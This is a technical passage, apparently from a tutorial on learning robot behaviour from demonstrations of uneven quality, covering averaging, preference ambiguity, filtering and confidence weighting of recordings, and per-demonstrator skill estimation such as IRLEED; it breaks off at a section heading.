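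The model trained only on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety in the moves of its training set, and they suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Voting cannot supply moves that the players rarely consider. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model, also trained only to predict, that won 163 of 200 games against a model from the 2024 study and lost 7. It attributes at least part of the gap to the older model's having been trained on players rated 1500 or below.

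Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors exactly in a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They fine-tuned a small language model on text by simulated experts about invented people and places. In one setting, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held a separately drawn false belief about each of the others. With 100 such experts, the model got over 80% of the questions right when it gave its most likely answer, but at a temperature of 1 it did little better than a single expert.

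### When errors do not cancel

The like-minded teachers, the chess players and the simulated experts all make largely independent errors around a common aim. Real operators may have learned from the same instructor, or struggle with the same awkward controller. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much a vote is worth when errors overlap. It concerns repeated answers from a language model, but the arithmetic carries over:

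effective number of votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With ρ at 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes counts as more than about 3.3. If an instructor teaches everyone to pause halfway across the table, adding fifty more of that instructor's pupils would help very little.

Abreu and colleagues found that a model can avoid shared misconceptions, provided that experts write mostly about what they know. The model then learns each fact largely from those who have it right. For two experts, the one who does better on a given question must also tend to supply more of the data on it. Robot recordings can easily have the opposite pattern. An operator who hesitates at a difficult point spends longer there, so a dataset cut into equal time steps contains more of that operator's data where they are weakest.

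Averaging can still work when most of the dataset is poor. The simulated experts were wrong 80% of the time, but in different ways, so the right answer got the most votes. If one wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes only make the mistake more certain, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves for language models. Three operators who share a bad habit will outvote one who lacks it, and adding more operators in the same proportion won't change that.

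Averaging costs can also mislead even when every error is independent, because mistakes with the cup don't cancel out. They add time or jerkiness and never take an operator below the frontier, whereas a teacher's weight can be too high or too low, and a rare chess blunder is outvoted. Suppose a thousand operators all aim for (4, 4), and each wastes a random amount of time, 4 units on average, without becoming any jerkier. Their average is close to (8, 4). The weights that minimise average suboptimality then lead to (6.47, 2.47), as they did with the single poor demonstration, because average time again exceeds average jerkiness by 4. With a million operators, we would get the same result and be more confident in it.

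Averaging is therefore safest when demonstrators differ in their weights, or when their mistakes raise all the cost features evenly. The evidence from chess better supports taking the most common action than matching average costs.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an engineer cannot estimate the demonstrators' mistakes from recordings alone and then correct for them. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, any reward function fits that behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce the same behaviour from it.

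Applied to the poor cup operator, their argument allows at least these four accounts:

| What the operator wants | How the operator plans |
|---|---|
| To move the cup quickly and smoothly | Badly, wasting time |
| To make exactly the movements in the recording | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit, whatever the reward |
| The opposite of quick and smooth | In a way that defeats the operator's own wishes |

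All four predict the same recordings. A forum post on the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, concludes that no amount of data will change their relative probabilities.

Ordinary IRL is also ambiguous, but less severely. If an analyst knows that the expert is noisily rational, how the environment works and how heavily the expert discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward up to "shaping", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Shaping assigns each state an arbitrary value, then adds to each action's reward the expected discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel out, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. The remaining candidates therefore all lead to the same behaviour in that environment, so picking the wrong one does no harm there. When the expert's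 biases are unknown, the wrong candidate may be the exact reverse of what the expert wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible combination of policy and reward would.

Preferring the simplest explanation may not single out the realistic account. The researchers measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. The second and third accounts in the table do very well on this measure because they require little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to spell out each bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The fourth account is about as short as the first because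 it only reverses two signs. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest because it depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and because the researchers only conjecture that realistic accounts are complex.

People often agree when they infer each other's wishes from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions. In the cup example, one such assumption is that less time and less jerkiness are better, which rules out the fourth account. Every remedy for uneven demonstrations adds a similar assumption, such as that most of the demonstrators are competent or that someone has ranked the recordings correctly.

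The added knowledge can be about the reward itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of tennis players choosing where to serve. If an analyst assumes that servers want to win and restricts the form their beliefs can take, the analyst can infer from their choices what they believe about their chances. An experimenter can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that passive observation can never separate preferences from confirmation bias, but that a block of interventions with zero reward can. That result covers biases that depend on the person's beliefs, so the experimenter still has to assume what kind of bias the person has.

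### Checking a dataset

No check can prove that a demonstrator had the right aim, but an engineer can look for the patterns that make averaging dangerous, starting with the easiest test.

One check is to plot each recording by its cost features, with a colour for each demonstrator. If the colours overlap in one compact cloud, or along a curve where people trade one cost for another, the demonstrators may well have similar preferences. A colour that sits above or to the right of the others suggests lower skill, or a feature missing from the model, such as a laptop in the cup's path. Comparing means with medians can also help. The four cup times have a median of 5.25 but a mean of 9, which suggests that the errors run in one direction.

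This plot shows only differences between demonstrators, so a fault they all share will not appear on it. Pan and colleagues found a similar limit with a program that learns to score demonstrations by telling demonstrators apart. When the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, the program's estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all of them were between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, and only 43–78% of what the program labelled good was actually good, although a later stage of training corrected many of these labels.

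One way to check whether averaging is harmless is to remove the worst tenth of the recordings, learn the weights again and see how much the resulting behaviour changes. The recordings can be ranked by a task score if there is one, or by their suboptimality under the weights already learned. It is better to compare behaviour than weights, because quite different weights can lead to similar behaviour. Repeating the exercise with a random tenth removed shows how much the behaviour changes anyway.

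With only four cup recordings, the nearest equivalent is to remove one at a time. Removing the poor one changes the arm's behaviour from (6.47, 2.47) to (4, 4), which cuts its time by 38%. Removing any of the good ones increases the time to between 7.2 and 7.7. The poor recording is worth checking before trusting the fit, because removing it changes the behaviour so much, and in the opposite direction from removing any of the others.

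A large shift shows that the result depends on a few recordings, but those recordings aren't necessarily bad. They may come from the only operator who knew about the white carpet. A small shift is reassuring only if poor recordings are rare, because removing one has less effect when many others are like it. Suppose that one recording in ten is like the poor one and the rest average (5, 5). The learned time is 4.9, and removing the poor recording reduces it by 18%, to 4. If five in ten are poor, the learned time is 9.7, but removing one of them reduces it by only 8%.

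One way to check whether averaging is harmless is to run the learned behaviour, measure its cost features and compare them separately with those of each recording kept out of training. These should preferably be all the recordings from a few demonstrators, so that no one's habits appear in both the training and held-out data.

A common shortcut is to measure how well a policy predicts the actions in held-out recordings. When some of those recordings are poor, a policy scores better by predicting their mistakes. Even apart from this problem, prediction error is a weak guide to success at the task. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested four kinds of imitation policy on a low-cost robot arm. With more training episodes, prediction error fell and success rose. But among versions of a policy trained on the same episodes, error and success were unrelated, so the error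 mostly reflected how much data the policy had seen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends running the full task as well, partly because demonstrations can contain errors and different operators' styles. Neither source tests IRL, but a learned reward function also has to be judged by the behaviour it produces.

Comparing features with the held-out average would bring back the original problem. Suppose the held-out recordings match the four cup demonstrations. The table shows the learner's margin on the feature where it does worse, and a negative margin means the demonstration was better.

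| Compared with | Margin of (6.47, 2.47) | Margin of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 2.53 | 1 |
| Good, slightly fast | −1.97 | 0.5 |
| Good, balanced | −1.47 | 1 |
| Good, slightly smooth | −0.97 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 2.53 | 1 |
| Dominated share | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The first row alone favours (6.47, 2.47). The separate comparisons favour (4, 4), without anyone having to label the recordings as good or poor.

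The dominated share has drawbacks as a score. A behaviour 0.01 slower than a recording fails to dominate it, just as one 10 slower does, and every extra feature gives the learner another way to fail. The margins show which of these has happened, if the engineer first puts the features on comparable scales.

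## Removing or down-weighting poor demonstrations

The simplest remedy for a poor recording is to delete it and fit the weights to the rest. Fitting the cup dataset without its poor demonstration gives (4, 4) again. A gentler remedy is to keep every recording but count the doubtful ones less. Both remedies need a quality score for at least some of the data, and that score is an outside assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

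### Choosing what to delete

Engineers commonly judge a recording by whether the attempt succeeded, who made it, how long it took or how smooth it was. These signals can disagree. All four cup operators got the cup across the table, so success doesn't separate them. Duration does identify the poor recording. Judging by smoothness would remove the wrong one, because the slightly fast good recording has a jerkiness of 5.5 and the poor one has 5. Deleting that good recording makes the arm slower still, at about (7.7, 2.1). Jerkiness per unit of time is even more misleading, because the poor recording scores 0.24 and the good ones between 0.8 and 1.2, which makes the poor one look like the best of the four.

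Filtering by duration can bias the result, because time is one of the cost features whose weight IRL is supposed to find. Suppose three skilled operators produce recordings with (time, jerkiness) values of (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2), all on the frontier. Their average time equals their average jerkiness, so the learner weights the two equally and chooses (4, 4). If an engineer deletes the slowest recording as "poor", the average becomes (3, 6). This filtering leads the learner to put about 68% of the weight on time and choose a faster, jerkier motion at (2.8, 5.8).

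### Deleting weaker operators' recordings

In their 2021 robomimic study, Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from different combinations of their six operators. The table shows how often two kinds of behavioural cloning succeeded at Square, the task of fitting a nut onto a rod. The plain clone uses only the current state, while the clone with memory uses a recurrent network to carry information forward from earlier time steps.

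| Recordings used | Plain clone | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Worse pair (100) | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better pair (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and worse pairs (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Better and okay pairs (200) | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators (300) | 52.7% | 78.0% |

Dropping the worse pair from the full dataset raised the plain clone's success by 4 points and lowered that of the clone with memory by 4. Each figure averages three training runs that typically varied by 3 to 7 points, so neither change is reliable. The contrast was clearer when the worse pair's recordings were added to a dataset containing only the better pair's, as the plain clone lost 12 points and the clone with memory gained 7. One plausible reason is that people do not act on the current state alone. A network with memory can tell whether an arm is approaching the nut for the first time or has just missed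 it, so it need not blend the actions for the two situations.

Demonstration quality still affected the cloned policy with memory. It scored 84% when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, higher than when trained on all 300 mixed demonstrations.

Outright failures did more damage. For another test, one operator recorded two attempts at the can task from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and throwing it out of the robot's reach in the other. The clone with memory succeeded 70% of the time when it learned from both. Two offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from recorded data and a reward, succeeded only 45% and 6% of the time, even though their reward marked the successful attempts. Deleting the failures would have worked better, because 100 good recordings of the task are enough for near-perfect results.

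Removing the worse Square recordings helped less with diffusion policies, a newer kind of policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) reports that a diffusion policy succeeded on Square 87% of the time when trained on all the recordings and 85% when trained on only the better half, as judged by the operators' skill labels. On Can, the same deletion raised success from 91% to 100%. The paper also tests a dataset from 15 lay users, whose recordings are longer and contain more trial and error. Keeping the better half of that dataset raised success from 31% to 71% on Can and from 44% to 73% on Square.

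Human quality labels may not be the best guide to which demonstrations to keep. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the trained policy's success. A variant that weights this estimate and a quality score equally beat selection by the true quality labels in three of five cases.

### What deletion loses

Weaker operators get into trouble more often, so their recordings often show how to get out of it. Without those recordings, a policy trained by behavioral cloning may have no example of what to do in those states. Sojib and colleagues give this as a reason not to discard every imperfect demonstration.

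An IRL learner with a simulator can work out how to recover by itself, but filtering can still remove evidence about what matters. Suppose one operator took a longer route to keep the cup away from a laptop. A filter on duration would delete the only recording in which an operator avoids a laptop. The learner would then have no reason to put weight on distance from the laptop, and the arm might carry the cup straight over the keyboard.

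Deleting whole recordings also discards the good parts of bad ones. The poor cup operator might have paused for 16 units of time at the starting position and then moved as well as anyone. Cutting out the pause would turn (21, 5) into something like (5, 5), which is as good as the balanced demonstration. This works only if the arm is in the same state at both ends of the cut. Otherwise, the edited recording contains a jump the arm could not make. Robotics researchers have tried filtering and weighting data at several scales. According to *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), one method weights entire datasets, another filters single state transitions, and a third scores short chunks of movement.

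### How far a weight has to fall

With confidence weighting, each demonstration gets a number c that says how much to trust it, and the learner fits a weighted average:

weighted average of f_k = Σ c_i × (f_k of demonstration i) ÷ Σ c_i

Deleting demonstrations is the special case in which every confidence c is 0 or 1. In the cup example, we can give each good demonstration a confidence of 1 and reduce the poor one's step by step. If the poor demonstration's share of the total confidence is p, the average time is 5 + 16p and the average jerkiness stays at 5. The learner's time exceeds its jerkiness by 16p, and the product of the two is 16. These two conditions determine its behaviour.

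| Confidence in the poor demonstration | Its share of the weight | Learned behaviour | Demonstrations dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | (6.47, 2.47) | 1 of 4 |
| 0.53 | 15% | (5.38, 2.98) | 2 of 4 |
| 0.33 | 10% | (4.88, 3.28) | 3 of 4 |
| 0.19 | 5.9% | (4.50, 3.56) | 4 of 4 |
| 0 | 0% | (4, 4) | 4 of 4 |

The poor operator's share of the weight must fall below about 6% before the arm is as fast as the fastest good operator. Halving the confidence in that operator's recording still leaves the arm slower than two of the three good operators. If the poor operator had taken 41 units of time instead of 21, the share would have to fall below 2.6%. A bad recording has more influence the further it is from the learner, so its weight has to shrink to match. A labeller who only calls it "doubtful" will not reduce the weight enough.

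### Scoring a fraction of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, worked out how to use scores for only part of a dataset. They assume that people can judge behaviour they could not produce, as basketball fans do. Their method scores single state-action pairs, here written x, and treats the dataset as a mixture in which a fraction α comes from an optimal policy:

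p(x) = α × p_optimal(x) + (1 − α) × p_other(x)

The confidence score r(x) is the probability that x came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then gives

p_optimal(x) = (r(x) ÷ α) × p(x)

If the scores are right, weighting every pair by r ÷ α turns an average over the mixed data into an average over optimal data, without requiring a purely optimal recording.

Their first method, 2IWIL, begins by estimating α as the mean of the available scores. It then trains a classifier g to predict scores for the unscored pairs. Let ℓ(g) be the penalty for the classifier's output if the pair is optimal and ℓ(−g) the penalty if it is not. A pair with score r should count partly as each:

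r × ℓ(g) + (1 − r) × ℓ(−g) = r × (ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + ℓ(−g)

The last term does not contain r, so the unscored pairs can help to estimate it. That makes the classifier steadier than one trained on the scored pairs alone. Finally, the method runs adversarial imitation with the weights in place:

min over policies, max over D, of E_learner[log D(x)] + E_data[(r(x) ÷ α) × log(1 − D(x))]

D is the adversarial classifier, and the learner receives −log D as its reward.

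Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation step. The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting scores. It dilutes the learner's behaviour with bad data until the blend resembles the dataset:

blend = α × p_learner + (1 − α) × p_other

Wu and colleagues prove that the blend matches the dataset only when the learner matches the optimal policy. They build the bad part of the blend from the scored pairs, each weighted by 1 − r. When α is small, the learner makes up little of the blend, so it gets little guidance from the classifier. They therefore raised the learner's share to 0.7 in their experiments, although α was about a third. This speeds up learning but biases the objective.

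They tested both methods on simulated bodies, such as a four-legged "ant", using equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, with scores for 20% of the pairs. Both did much better than ordinary adversarial imitation on the same mixture, and IC-GAIL came close to optimal in four tasks. The unscored data helped a good deal. A version that used only the scored pairs reached about 0.2 on a walking task and at least 0.4 on the others, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. The full methods also gained least on the walking task.

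In these experiments, a classifier trained on the demonstrations produced the scores instead of a human labeller. Both methods were robust when Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores, but a lenient labeller's errors would not average to zero as that noise does. If someone scores the good cup demonstrations 0.9 and the poor one 0.5, the poor one keeps 16% of the weight and the arm takes 5.4 units of time. If the labeller scores state-action pairs instead, the poor demonstration still makes up 58% of the time steps, so its score would have to fall to about 0.045 to limit it to 6% of the weighted data.

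### Learning the weights in two loops

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) object in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* that cautious and generous labellers will score the same recording differently. With their method, CAIL, people only rank a few recordings, and the algorithm learns the confidence scores.

It uses two losses. The inner loss measures how well the learner imitates the demonstrations, weighted by the current confidence scores. The outer loss checks the result against the ranking. The inner learner is adversarial IRL, a form of adversarial imitation whose classifier contains a reward function, so the program can add up the learned reward over each ranked recording. Whenever a worse recording gets more reward than a better one, the outer loss charges a penalty equal to the difference. Each round has three steps, with θ for the learner's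 parameters, c for the confidence scores, and a and b for step sizes:

1. trial step: θ′ = θ − a × (gradient of the inner loss with respect to θ, using c)
2. new scores: c ← c − b × (gradient of the outer loss at θ′ with respect to c)
3. real step: θ ← θ − a × (gradient of the inner loss with respect to θ, using the new c)

The trial step is used only to determine how the confidence scores affect the ranking. A state-action pair's confidence rises if learning from it moves θ in a direction that improves the ranking, and falls if it moves θ the other way. Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that the outer loss never increases if the step size is small enough and the two losses move θ in sufficiently similar directions. The second condition is strong, because learning from very bad demonstrations may well move θ in a direction that worsens the ranking.

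The CAIL experiments used a ranking of 5% of the demonstrations, or 10 of 200 for one simulated arm. CAIL had the highest average return in all four settings, including a real robot arm that moved a bottle past an obstacle. Its lead over the next best method was statistically significant on the simulated reaching task (p = 0.000005) and the real arm (p = 0.02), but not on the ant (p = 0.14) or a simulated bottle-moving arm (p = 0.10). In those last two settings, 2IWIL came second even though the scores it was given were evenly spaced values made up from the ranking.

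The ranking helps only where it disagrees with the learned reward. In the cup example, the weights learned from all four demonstrations give the good ones costs of 4.8 to 5.2 and the poor one 9.4. A ranking that only places the poor one last already agrees with those weights, so the outer loss is zero, the confidence scores don't change, and the arm stays slow. If time should instead have 70% of the weight, someone might rank the slightly fast demonstration above the slightly smooth one. The learned weights put that pair in the opposite order, so the outer loss pushes the weight on time up, which can happen by lowering the poor demonstration's confidence score. Close comparisons between good demonstrations are therefore more useful here than ranking the poor one last.

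(Other methods infer the weights from who made each recording, with no scores at all.)

### Automatic quality scores

For large datasets, robotics researchers have proposed scoring demonstrations automatically. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) introduced DemInf, which bases its score on how much a demonstration's states and actions reveal about each other. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) defines a demonstration's quality by how much it reduces the trained policy's prediction error on a small set of desirable examples. This ties the score to the learned policy, but someone has to choose the examples, and that choice determines what counts as good.

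Sojib and colleagues wanted a score that needs no training at all. They treat the position of the robot's hand as a signal, use a Fourier transform to split it into frequencies, and add up the power:

score = Σ over three directions, Σ over all frequencies, of |X(frequency)|²

X is the transformed signal, and a higher score is supposed to mean a jerkier and therefore worse demonstration. Across policies trained on eight combinations of dataset, task and input type, average success rose from 58% without deletion to 74% after deleting the worst half of demonstrations by this score. It was 72% with deletion by the true labels, 71% with DemInf and 53% with CUPID. Scoring a dataset took about 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

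The researchers also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave, and used each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations to adapt a general-purpose robot model. Keeping only the best 60% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. Success improved for all five people, though each figure comes from only 20 trial runs.

It is less clear what the score measures. By Parseval's theorem, the power of a signal summed over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of its squared values. The formula as published therefore adds up the hand's squared distance from the origin at every time step and multiplies the total by the number of steps. Shuffling the order of the positions would not change the result. Unless the software leaves out some frequencies or rescales the result, the score mostly penalizes long recordings, whether or not they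 are jerky. That would still work well on robomimic, where the weakest operators took about twice as long as the best. Sojib and colleagues compared the score with path length and jerk but not with duration, so before using it, it is worth checking whether a simple step count does as well.

They acknowledge that a smooth failure could get a good score, and an audit published the following month tested such errors. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) built a simple simulated task in which an arm carries an object to a goal. He took successful recordings from a scripted controller and damaged 40% of them. In one condition, he added small disturbances, such as shaky movements or an early end. In the other, the gripper opened halfway and dropped the object. He then tested how well seven scores identified the damaged recordings, and whether deleting the flagged ones improved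 a clone trained on the rest. Every clone trained on 150 recordings, so none benefited from having more data.

Detection in the table is the chance that a score ranks a random clean recording above a random damaged one. Guessing would give 0.5, and anything lower means the score tends to rank damaged recordings above clean ones.

| Score | Detection: small disturbances | Detection: dropped object | Success after deletion: dropped object |
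|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (uses states) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Agreement with typical path (uses states) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Outlier detection on actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Spread of actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Combined action score | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27% |
| No deletion | | | 36% |
| Perfect deletion | | | 63% |

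Outlier detection worked well on small disturbances. Deleting what it flagged raised success from 55% to 71%, compared with 72% for perfect deletion. It was barely better than guessing at finding dropped objects, and no score based on actions alone clearly improved the policy in that case. Four of the five scores left the policy's success rate below the 36% it reached without deletion, though with three training runs each, those drops could be chance. The score based on the spread of actions ranked every shaky recording above every clean one because more varied actions receive a higher score.

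Good detection was not enough either. The two scores that use states both found most of the dropped objects, but the resulting policies differed by 11 points, and the better one closed less than half of the gap to perfect deletion. Bedi suggests that small disturbances average out as recordings accumulate, but the error from a gripper that always opens at the wrong moment does not.

The audit covers one toy task with artificial damage, and he chose the dropped object knowing it would hardly show in the actions. The success rates could be quite different on real recordings. Even so, a score can miss faults in anything it doesn't measure. Sojib and colleagues' score uses only the position of the hand, so a recording in which the hand follows the usual path but drops the object on the way would pass.

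### Keeping everything and labelling the quality

Since 2025, several robotics groups have stopped deleting poor data and instead give the policy a quality label as an extra input. During training, the policy learns what people do in a given state under each label, "good" or "poor". At run time, the engineer always sets the label to "good". The network can still learn from the poor recordings what objects look like and how they move, without learning to act badly when the label is "good".

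*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence trained on demonstrations of mixed quality, failures, and recordings of earlier models at work. Each recording is labeled with its length, and people rated its quality from 1 to 5 and marked the segments where the robot made a mistake. All of these labels are left out of 15% of training examples, so the model also learns to act without them. At run time, the model is given a rating of 5, a label of no mistakes, and a length that is longer than only 15% of the recordings of that task.

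The engineers can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. They compute the model's prediction with and without them and move further in the direction of the difference:

adjusted prediction = with labels + β × (with labels − without labels)

They set β between 1.3 and 2.2. On tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, a version trained without the labels did worse throughout, most clearly in successes per hour. A version trained without the earlier models' recordings also did worse. But those recordings included runs by highly trained specialists, so the second comparison does not show that the poor data helped.

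A learned critic can replace some human ratings, which are expensive to collect. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a critic to predict how well each short chunk of movement will turn out. It labels each chunk based on that prediction, or leaves the label blank when the prediction is uncertain. But the method labels all human demonstrations as good, so it accounts for varying quality only in the robot's experience and wouldn't help when human operators vary in skill.

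Because these methods imitate, they are limited to roughly what the good group does, while IRL is not. On the cup data, a policy given the label "good" would behave roughly like the three good operators, around (5, 5), while IRL on the same three recordings reaches (4, 4). Giving IRL the label as an input would add little here, because separate cost weights for "good" would depend only on the good recordings, just as they do when the others are deleted.

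One way past the limit is to repeat the process on the policy's own attempts. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) labels each attempt separately on six attributes, according to the quarter of the data it falls in. The method then sets all six labels to the best quarter, collects new attempts from the policy, and labels those by what they achieved. Separate labels make it unnecessary to decide how much smoothness to trade for speed, but the data may not contain the requested combination, in which case the policy would have to produce the first example itself. The fastest cup recording, for instance, is also the roughest, and no operator reached 4.5 on both speed and smoothness.

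## Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Many datasets have no quality scores but do record who made each demonstration. An operator who has made several poor demonstrations will probably make more, so a program can estimate one skill level per person from all of that person's data, without being told who is skilled. It can do this while it learns the reward or the policy.

### Noisy rationality

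Most of these methods assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not every time. Psychologists and economists have long written this as

P(action) = exp(β × reward of the action) ÷ Σ exp(β × reward), with the sum running over all available actions

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably a person picks the better action. Suppose one of two actions is worth one unit of reward more than the other. A person with β = 0 picks the better one 50% of the time, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

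MaxEnt IRL applies the same model to whole trajectories but uses one β for all operators, so a single poor recording makes all of them look sloppy or indifferent to whatever was wasted in it. With a separate β for each operator, the learner can instead infer that only the one who made that recording is unreliable.

### Precision and bias in IRLEED

Beliaev and Pedarsani build on this in a method they call IRLEED. Each demonstrator i has a precision β_i and a reward bias ε_i. The bias is a list of numbers, one per feature, that shifts the weights the person acts on away from the true ones. In terms of cost, and where actions have predictable results, the model is

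P_i(trajectory) = exp(−β_i × Σ_k (w_k + ε_ik) × f_k) ÷ Z_i

where Z_i again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The joint likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the people and all their recordings. IRLEED looks for the shared weights, biases and precisions that make it as large as possible. If everyone gave the same number of recordings, this is the same as minimising

loss(w, ε, β) = Σ_i [β_i × Σ_k (w_k + ε_ik) × f̄_ik + log Z_i]

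where f̄_ik is person i's average on feature k. (Where actions have uncertain results, the model works action by action and scores each action by its reward plus the rewards it is likely to lead to.)

The three gradients all depend on the gap between what a person did and what the model expects of that person, gap_ik = f̄_ik − E_i[f_k]:

- shared weights: ∂loss ÷ ∂w_k = Σ_i β_i × gap_ik
- biases: ∂loss ÷ ∂ε_ik = β_i × gap_ik
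- precisions: ∂loss ÷ ∂β_i = Σ_k (w_k + ε_ik) × gap_ik

The gradient for the shared weights is the MaxEnt IRL gradient with each person's contribution multiplied by their precision, β. Learning stops when the β-weighted average of the demonstrated features equals the β-weighted average of the expected ones, so an imprecise person has little influence on the shared weights. The bias gradient is ordinary feature matching for one person at a time. The precision gradient compares the cost of a person's demonstrations with the expected cost under the model, both computed with the weights that the person seems to act on. If the demonstrations have a higher cost than expected, the learner lowers that person's precision, and if they have a lower cost, it raises it.

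Setting every precision to 1 and every bias to zero gives back standard IRL.

In the cup example, each of the four recordings comes from a different operator. We set the biases to zero for now and assume, as in the earlier MaxEnt IRL calculation, that the possible trajectories are spread evenly over the achievable area. Solving for the weights and precisions together gives the following.

| Operator | Estimated precision | Share of the weighted average |
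|---|---|---|
| Good, slightly fast | 1.49 | 31% |
| Good, balanced | 1.54 | 32% |
| Good, slightly smooth | 1.59 | 33% |
| Poor | 0.20 | 4% |

Although nobody labelled the poor recording, the weighted average is (5.7, 5.0) instead of (9, 5). The behaviour with the lowest cost is about (4.27, 3.75), which dominates all four demonstrations. When all demonstrators shared one precision, the same model led to (5.4, 3.0).

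The correction works because the estimated precision is roughly inversely proportional to a person's suboptimality. A recording's influence on the shared weights is its precision times its excess over the model's expected value. When the excess doubles, the precision roughly halves, so the influence hardly changes. If the poor operator had taken 41 units of time instead of 21, IRLEED's result would have moved only to (4.31, 3.71), and MaxEnt IRL's to (6.7, 2.4).

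### Tests on simulated and human players

The main experiments build IRLEED on top of IQ-Learn, an IRL method in which one neural network represents both the reward and the policy. For each demonstrator, Beliaev and Pedarsani add a precision and a second network that represents the bias. Comparing IRLEED with plain IQ-Learn therefore isolates the effect of these two additions.

For the simulated moon lander, each set of three demonstrators was made by disturbing a trained policy. Demonstrators with low precision chose actions partly at random, and those with low accuracy had a distorted idea of which actions were good. The methods learned from recordings alone, without practising in the simulator. Scores in the last three columns are multiples of the best demonstrator's return, averaged over 30 repetitions.

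| Precision, accuracy | Best demonstrator's return | Cloning with skill estimates (ILEED) | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 171 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Low, high | 213 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| High, low | 166 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| High, high | 277 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in every setting with flawed data and lost almost nothing on clean data. It did not fully make up for the flaws. Its score of about 229 (1.34 times 171) was well short of the 277 that an undisturbed demonstrator earned, and it reached only about 189 with precise but inaccurate demonstrators.

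The IRLEED paper also reports a grid-world test in which the learner had to work out which squares were worth reaching. The test covered 121 combinations of demonstrator precision and accuracy, each with five demonstrators who gave 40 trajectories each. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than MaxEnt IRL's. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased. In one case, the demonstrators visited the wrong corner of the grid too often. MaxEnt IRL learned a false reward for that corner, most of which IRLEED removed. The test favours IRLEED because the demonstrators' behaviour exactly matched IRLEED's model of human behaviour.

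The test with human data used two Atari games. It combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players, and the learner had to train offline.

| Game and data | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and humans | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and humans | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

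Only IRLEED gained much from the human recordings, and on the combined data it scored 17% more than IQ-Learn on average. The humans outscored the program, averaging 1,801 points to its 1,285 in Space Invaders, and they also did better at Qbert. Their recordings were hard to use because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing from the simulator. The result shows that IRLEED can usefully combine sources that don't match, but it gives little evidence of whether IRLEED can tell skilled people from unskilled ones.

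The dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, mixed recordings of an expert program with a return of 3,457, a half-trained one with 2,121 and a barely trained one with 216. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on this mixture, but worse than it did on the expert's recordings alone. In a case like this, if someone can identify the expert, deleting the other recordings is the better choice.

### ILEED and VILD

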